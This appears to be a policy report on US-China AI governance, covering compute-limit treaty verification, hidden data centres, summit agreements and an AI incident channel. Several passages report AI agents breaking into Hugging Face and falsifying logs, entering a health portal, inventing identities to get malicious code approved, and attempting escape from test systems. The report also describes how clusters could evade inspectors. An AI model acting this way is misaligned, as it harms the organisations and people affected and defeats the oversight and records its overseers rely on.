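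The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. This number is a stand-in for danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the training and watch over it.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking.

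The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered models near the state of the art in 2025. Countries would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

Verification would start with declarations. Within 120 days, each country would hand over a register of its clusters that lists the location, type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Governments would also report in advance any training run above 10²² FLOP and include all the code and data.

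Because a country could leave clusters off the register, coalition members would also look for undeclared ones. They could use satellite pictures, electricity records, chip sales and tip-offs from insiders, and would offer those insiders asylum. If the evidence pointed to a particular building, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

This inspection power is limited because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. An inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, and those two countries would at first be the only members. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of a 41-member council. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, but the other side would still lack proof.

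New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a handful of companies make the essential parts. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to a registered site. China's growing chip industry complicates this, though Scher and colleagues still think tracking is feasible.

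Inspectors would then need to know how the registered chips were being used. The draft allows companies to run existing models for customers but not to train large new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so slow cables could prevent it but still let companies run models. Inspectors could also measure electricity and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If doubts remained, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

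All this would require a country to give up a good deal of secrecy. The coalition's technical staff would see the code and data for larger training runs and could ask for copies of the model. The draft forbids inspectors to carry data away and allows lighter checks at military sites. But it also requires the technical staff to pass everything they receive to both the United States and China. An American company that reported a training run could end up informing its Chinese competitors, which is the risk Bucknall and colleagues warn against in their test.

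Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without entering a site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left, but could not go in. Inspectors outside a data centre would learn less, because its heat and power use show that it is busy but not what it is training.

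Better technology could help rivals check each other. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip busy with an undeclared job might answer late, which could alert the auditor without revealing anything about the job itself. Monitoring devices inside the chips could check more, but Scher and colleagues expected reliable ones to take another two to five years and had seen little recent progress.

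### How long cheating would take

A cheat could avoid registration by using exactly 16 H100s and being patient. The draft's own figures show how long it would take to reach the banned level:

- One H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers.
- Chips spend some of their time waiting for data. At half its top speed, each chip does about 989 trillion 8-bit operations a second.
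- Sixteen chips together do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take about 63 million seconds, or two years.

The same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues concede that people could secretly reach this lower level, but they think the higher one is impractical because it would take two years.

A larger hidden site would be much faster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what might reveal such sites. Table 4 combines its findings with Scher and colleagues' times.

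Table 4. Hidden clusters of different sizes

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What might give the site away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Huge demand for power and cooling |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Cooling towers unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Little, as hospitals and hotels have similar cooling |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container |
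| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Sales records or an informant |

Passing the limit would breach the treaty but would not in itself be a catastrophe. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, however, could far exceed the limit. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a site could do that much computation in a little over three weeks.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites of this size if nobody is trying to hide them. Their evidence is thin, because it rests mainly on one computer program, which detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state actively hiding its chips could have a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

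There are enough untraced chips to fill a data center. Of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further searching would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

### Objections and replies

A determined state has several ways to hide a large project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find undersea data centres or detect training spread over many small clusters. A site's power use may not reveal it either. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, which the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. It is unclear whether anyone could build an undersea site big enough to train a frontier model, and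 *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied how easy such a site would be to detect.

Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. They estimate that the top AI companies together have only about 5,000 researchers, so a rival could notice if many of them disappeared from view. The prospect of leaks would reassure both governments only if insiders in both countries had a realistic chance of escaping punishment.

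More efficient training is a harder problem because it would shorten the times in Table 4. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, 16 H100s could do in 27 days what would take them two years now. To preserve the two-year delay, the coalition would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so heat and power use would reveal less and less.

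The draft would address this by banning research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. The ban on large training runs therefore depends on a research ban that is even harder to check. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed.

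Negotiators could make cheating easier to catch by setting a higher limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level in Scher and colleagues' draft. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that limit. But the higher limit would also let countries openly build much more powerful models.

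Some object that the scheme is too intrusive and could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that owners would keep their chips, and that American inspectors already work full-time in nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses. They add that superintelligence itself could concentrate power in the hands of ten people or fewer. This reply is strong for readers who think superintelligence is coming soon, but those who doubt it will see a definite loss of privacy in return for protection from an uncertain danger.

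Scher and colleagues expect governments to reach a full treaty only in stages. Early steps would include secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with modest agreements.

### Three Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It was a teleprinter line, not a telephone, and each side wrote in its own language. They exchanged machines so that each could print the other's alphabet. Each side also supplied the keys for decoding its own messages, so neither had to reveal its most secret codes.

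Operators regularly sent test messages over the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but nobody could verify that a message was true. The hotline was still useful, because in a crisis each leader might badly want the other to believe him. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the aid of a damaged American ship, not joining the fighting.

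The planned US-China incident channel has a similar purpose, but it is useless until somebody notices that something is wrong. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, whereas a government may not know what an AI agent at a private company is doing, especially if the agent falsifies its logs, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other so closely that they risked collision, and some did collide. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks and set out signals for announcing a ship's next move, but it did not limit the size of either navy. The two navies exchanged advance warnings of dangerous exercises and information about collisions and near misses. Checking was fairly easy because the crews on both sides had seen the same event. Naval officers from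 the two countries met every year to review the complaints.

Rivals could make a similar agreement about AI without giving up any capability, for example by promising not to test agents on each other's hospitals or power grids. But an AI incident may leave evidence only on one company's computers, where the other side cannot see it. Captains also took orders from the governments that made the agreement, whereas AI agents mostly belong to private firms. And sailors already had international rules for avoiding collisions, while governments still need to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

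The day after the naval agreement, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement known as SALT I, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both promised to stay within the limits, not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to hide weapons from those satellites. Each side then counted the other's weapons from space, with no inspectors on the ground.

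Satellites could be used to verify SALT I because the negotiators limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build. Satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. The 1963 test ban had likewise left out underground nuclear explosions, which were hard to detect until seismic experts improved their methods.

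Large data centres are AI's closest equivalent to missile silos, and satellites could help the United States and China check a promise about how many each would build. But a data centre training a banned model may look from above just like one answering customers' questions, so checking a promise about what happens inside would require inspectors or trustworthy monitoring equipment. Developers may also eventually fit the computing needed for a dangerous model into a shipping container, which would be harder to spot than a silo.

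## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, the leaders of the United States and China have promised to hold talks on AI, declared that people should keep control of certain military decisions, and decided to set up a line for warnings. The two countries have signed no treaty on AI and have not yet agreed to anything about it that a satellite or an inspector could check. After each meeting, the two governments gave separate accounts of what they had agreed, and these do not always match.

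### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Each side mentioned the agreement briefly in its own summary of the meeting.

The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, according to Asia Society's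 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator took part in the talks as supporting agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments differed more in purpose. China seems to have treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. For Chinese diplomats, export controls were relevant to AI because they affect what Chinese companies can build. The governments never held a second session.

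In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to ...". MacCarthy and Schonander describe this as two parallel declarations rather than a bargain, because each side already thought the policy sensible and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. The declarations cover only the decision itself, so either country could still let AI interpret radar warnings or recommend targets to the person who decides.

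As of July 2026, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped run it had both ended after the change of American president in January 2025.

### Beijing, May 2026

Both governments returned to the subject after the American company Anthropic built a model that alarmed them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and would not be released publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to protect their own systems. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

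Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China the technology. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks they then came to see a danger that American companies could develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. In Washington, Bessent was warning that attackers could use AI against American banks.

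When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had described a more specific "protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also describes misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a worry for both countries.

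Bessent said meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. Quartz reported that in July the governments were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September, but had not settled who would attend, where they would meet, or what they would discuss. China now wanted technical rather than political talks, the reverse of its approach in Geneva. But MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, which would have made the first meeting political again.

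That same summer, AI agents began causing incidents that nobody had ordered. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian health portal in June, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article.

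Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk, before these incidents, but the incidents may explain why the subject changed. In May, Bessent worried about who might get hold of a model. After the September summit, he also mentioned agents that nobody could control as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### Washington, September 2026

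By the end of Xi's state visit, on 25 September, the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Each government had previously dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as a ploy to help the other. Trump called them a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States.

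The White House published its account late that night, and China's State Council published its own the next day. Table 5 compares the passages on AI from both accounts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

Table 5. The September agreement in two versions

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
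| Their status | The countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A "communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI incidents" |

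The US and Chinese sentences are so alike that officials probably worked from a common draft. The most visible difference is what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". China kept writing "AI".

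Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two versions probably cover the same incidents. But the passages don't define the term, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary agent was not "super intelligence."

It is also unclear whether the dialogue has begun. According to the American version, it already existed in September, and both versions mention a "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. That earlier exchange may have taken place the weekend before the summit, when Bessent and Chinese officials discussed the channel. However, Yeni Şafak describes the November talks as the first.

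The two governments also differed over how far the talks should go. Guo called them a pathway to global governance of AI and wanted the UN at its centre. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump was reluctant to accept any new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

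China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system caused a military incident, the military channel might matter more than the AI channel, but neither government has explained how the two would work together.

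### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China published its account on the day of the meeting. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Bloomberg summarises the Chinese account as saying that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets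 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's account contained no limits on military AI.

The United States had not yet published an account when The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report. The American version is known only from remarks Trump and Bessent made on 20 November.

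Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", a change from his earlier argument that regulating AI would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent's claim about military decisions was more specific, but he put it in three ways in one television interview, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

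- People should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

Taken literally, the first version covers even a single drone's choice of target. The second leaves out minor actions. The third applies only to the start of an operation, so a general could approve an offensive and then let AI choose every target. It is unknown which version Xi accepted, if any, because China published only the general statement about human control on this point.

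In late November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By the end of the month, there seems to have been no American text on Shenzhen and no report of a separate session of the dialogue. The governments may have counted the summit as the November exchange. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

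### The incident channel, step by step

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two countries have agreed on, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work if, for example, an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to China's health ministry, as one entered an Australian government portal in June.

OpenAI would first have to notice the problem and then tell the US government. The September passages on AI do not require it to report, and they do not name an agency to receive reports. OpenAI could therefore decide to fix the problem quietly, especially if it feared a lawsuit or a diplomatic row.

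American officials would then have to decide whether the incident met the threshold for telling China. The experts VOA interviewed had different incidents in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Table 6 uses these examples as if they were rules.

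Table 6. Which incidents would require a notice?

| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a foreign health portal | Yes | Only if it does serious harm |
| An agent breaks into an AI platform in its own country | Yes | Only if it does serious harm |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes |
| A company stops an agent before it leaves a test system | No | No |

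Triolo's trigger would require the United States to tell China about the health portal, while Chan's would require this only if the agent had done serious damage. A low threshold would catch problems earlier, but it would also force each government to make embarrassing admissions more often and could produce so many notices that officials stopped taking them seriously.

The last row of the table may be the most important for safety, because every developer can learn from a failed escape about a weakness in its own systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would divide incidents into unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Companies would probably resist reporting the research incidents, because doing so would reveal what they are working on. A government that ordered an attack would not use the channel to report it.

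If the United States sent a notice about the portal, someone in China would have to receive it. Triolo suggested technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Sisson thought both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A health portal would fall somewhere between these two levels. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give, and neither government has since publicly named its contact point.

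Agreeing on what the notice should include would be harder. China would want to know how the agent got in, what it copied and whether it was still active. A full answer would help Chinese engineers fix the vulnerability, but it would also show them how an American model finds weaknesses and perhaps which other systems it could enter. Singer argues that the two countries should not tell each other how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data. A similar rule for incidents might let the United States name the damaged system without disclosing the method. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

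Nobody has said publicly what would happen next. China might ask OpenAI to shut the agent down, delete any patient records and hand over its logs, but the September passages do not require the United States to do any of this or even reply.

China might also discover the intrusion first and use the channel to ask whether the agent was American, which may be the channel's best use. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and gives this as a reason to keep channels open. CISS is right that a quick explanation could help, but China would have to believe it, and the channel, like the Cold War hotline, provides no way to prove that a message is true. Intelligence agencies also break into foreign government databases, and "a company's agent did it" would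 be a convenient excuse for them.

### Chips and the price of safety

Chinese officials have long described American export controls as an attempt to contain their country. Xinhua's commentary *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026), published during the September summit, urged the two countries to use their strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". Beijing might understandably find American offers of cooperation hard to trust, because one part of the US government asks it to work together on AI safety while another tries to limit the computing power its companies can use.

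This conflict suggests a bargain that analysts call "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for China's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject the idea in 2026, as it did in 2024. One reason is that China could use the chips at once and the United States could not take them back, whereas a promise about safety is hard to check and easy to abandon. For a government concerned with relative gains, this is a bad trade even if both countries end up safer.

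MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any bargaining over safety. They want each country to take precautions for its own sake and share what it learns, regardless of what the other does. Their objection makes sense, because a government that can trade its precautions for concessions has a reason to withhold some until it is offered more. They say the same rule means Washington should not use safety talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. China would see that as another attempt to hold back its industry.

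Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, wants tighter chip controls but wants to keep them out of the safety talks. He argues that even much stricter controls would not prevent cooperation on safety. He hopes the talks will eventually constrain Chinese AI development and, to a modest degree, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of the talks.

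Keeping chips off the agenda removes the subject that Chinese officials most wanted to discuss in Geneva, and with it one of their reasons to make concessions. But offering chips may now win fewer concessions than it once did. The Trump administration has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, but China delayed purchases while its officials argued over whether buying would deepen its dependence on the United States. In November Bessent said that Chinese orders were still few. A bargain would therefore probably have to include better chips than the H200, which Washington least wants to sell.

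On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad without buying restricted chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

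The departments run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped to draft the November curbs, according to The Straits Times, and both men sat beside Trump when he met Xi. Bessent has also been the main American official speaking about the incident channel. He sees no contradiction between the curbs and the channel, and describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. The administration is less united on selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured it, while Trump has said he would sell only older chips and would not mind selling none.

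Washington has also controlled access to models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. Triolo has suggested that the United States consider letting China benefit from such models solely to defend its critical infrastructure, though he calls giving Chinese institutions access "politically radioactive" in Washington. If a criminal group attacked both countries with a similar model, Chinese hospitals and power companies might be less well prepared, and the United States would then have helped cause the kind of crisis its incident channel is meant to contain.

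### What unofficial talks contributed

Experts from the two countries kept meeting while their governments did not. In these Track II dialogues, participants speak for themselves and not for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS began the best-known series on AI in 2019. More than 30 people, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, attended the 13th round in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

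Participants in Dubai worked on a way to rank AI risks by severity and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". This matters for an incident channel because two governments cannot share a threshold if they use its terms differently. The Chinese word *anquan* adds a further complication because it can mean either safety or security. The participants also played through two scenarios, one about threats from non-state actors and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

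Both subjects appeared in official talks the following year. Bessent spoke of non-state actors in May 2026, and by the autumn the governments were discussing agents that act without permission. This does not show that the experts influenced the governments, because Mythos and the summer's incidents would have brought up the same subjects even without the Dubai meeting. There is better evidence that the governments influenced the experts. CISS reports that the participants built on what Biden and Xi had said in Lima when they discussed AI and nuclear weapons.

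Track II talks may have done more to preserve knowledge. When the Geneva channel ended, people in both countries still knew each other and had practised discussing accidents. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. As deputy director of CISS, Xiao has an interest in showing that Track II talks are useful, but anyone setting up the new dialogue could draw on people who had taken part in them.

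### Confidence-building or the limit of cooperation

The two countries may be building confidence in small steps. Conditions have improved since Geneva. Singer points out that China has invested more in AI safety, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results of Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks similar to his company's own. A shared worry makes delegations more likely to come to discuss the same thing. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

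The talks have also survived some strain. Xi called for more coordination on AI three days after the American curbs of 16 November, which could have given him a reason to drop it from the agenda. His call is only limited evidence that the talks are resilient, because he gave up nothing by making it and had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Trump, whom he hoped to dissuade from imposing further controls.

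McGuire, by contrast, said that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was also doubtful after Shenzhen, and did not expect summits to change the American decision to compete with China. The next Congress, which meets in January, may press for stricter chip controls. The Geneva channel did not continue after Biden left office, and much now depends on Trump, who told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

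McGuire accepts part of both readings, since he also thinks dialogue can build confidence and help the two governments understand the risks. A channel for incidents could be useful even if the United States and China never agree on anything more ambitious, but so far they have only promised to build one. Neither has publicly required its companies to report to it, set a threshold or named the people who would answer. The limit McGuire describes therefore fits the evidence better for now.

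Sending a notice through the channel would suggest that a government takes it seriously, particularly if the notice embarrassed that government. A country that regarded the channel as a diplomatic gesture would have little reason to admit, for example, that one of its own companies' AI agents had broken into a rival's hospital.

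## Which multilateral commitments rivals have signed or refused

The United States and China have also had to decide whether to sign joint statements on AI that dozens of other governments helped write. Signing one is less risky for a government than admitting an accident to a rival, because the statements are not treaties and nobody checks compliance. But they contain different commitments, so comparing their signatories gives some idea of what rivals will accept together.

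### Three powers and nine texts

Four of the nine texts come from the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The General Assembly also passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023 on the responsible military use of AI.

Table 7. Positions on the main multilateral texts

| Text | Main content | United States | China | Russia |
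|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Plan to study frontier risks and develop safety tests | Joined | Joined | Not listed |
| US-led Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Principles for safe AI that helps development | Led it | Co-sponsored it | Did not force a vote |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Not listed |
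| China-led Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Help for poorer countries to build and use AI | Supported it | Led it | Did not force a vote |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Goals for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Not listed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and growth | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military summit, The Hague, February 2023 | General call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
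| Military summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Principles that include human control in nuclear decisions | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| Military summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | More concrete principles on responsibility and testing | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The entries for the four AI summits follow official lists, while those for the military summits follow press reports. Accounts of China's part in New Delhi differ, but the official list confirms that it joined the declaration. An Indian embassy's copy of the AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) lists China 15th, Russia 65th and the United States 86th. The list grew from 88 countries and organisations to 91 within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

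Russia's position is harder to establish. It is not among the 28 countries named, along with the European Union, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but it may have refused to sign or may never have been invited. The UN General Assembly adopted both the American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and the Chinese one, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. This shows that no state objected strongly enough to demand a vote, but not that every state supported the resolutions.

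Co-sponsorship is stronger evidence of a government's support, because the government has to ask for it. Neither China nor Russia was among the first sponsors of the American draft, but China later joined, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). GZERO Media (2024) also counts Russia as a supporter, but the UN's record of the decision does not confirm this. Russia was not among the first co-sponsors of China's draft either, according to the list in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024).

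### Do rivals sign only what costs them little?

One explanation for the pattern is that rivals sign together only when a text demands little of them. This is testable only if "demands" means what a state must do or give up to comply. If the word covered any reason a government might have for refusing, the explanation could never be wrong.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, the strongest language in any of the six civilian texts. But governments promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". They said that developers had a particular responsibility to test their systems, but did not commit to requiring those tests. Because the declaration required no specific action, China and the United States could both agree that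 the danger was grave.

Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit went further in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models that could pose severe risks, and planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody took precautions. A model might reach one by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, or by deceiving its overseers and copying itself without permission. A government that took these thresholds seriously would eventually have to say that one of its own companies' models was too dangerous.

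China took part in the discussions that day but is not among the 27 countries that signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which gives no reason. It is plausible that China found the text too demanding, but Brazil and Ireland also joined at Bletchley and did not sign in Seoul, and that explanation can hardly apply to Ireland, since the European Union signed. Some Chinese industry was willing to go further than the Chinese government. The 16 companies that signed a parallel set of safety commitments in Seoul, which included publishing how they would measure the risks of their models, came from China as well as the United States, Europe and the Middle East.

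The United States' refusal to sign the statement from the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris is the clearest case of a state rejecting a commitment that would have required almost nothing of it. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) favours AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable, but it sets no thresholds and requires no tests. Its listed signatories include Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po as well as China, which suggests that the text required little of states in particular.

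The Trump administration may have disliked what the statement endorsed more than what it required. Signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and called for avoiding market concentration in an industry that American companies lead. A year later, the United States voted against the panel's members. In New Delhi, by contrast, governments promised to respect national sovereignty and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", both of which suited the administration. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel.

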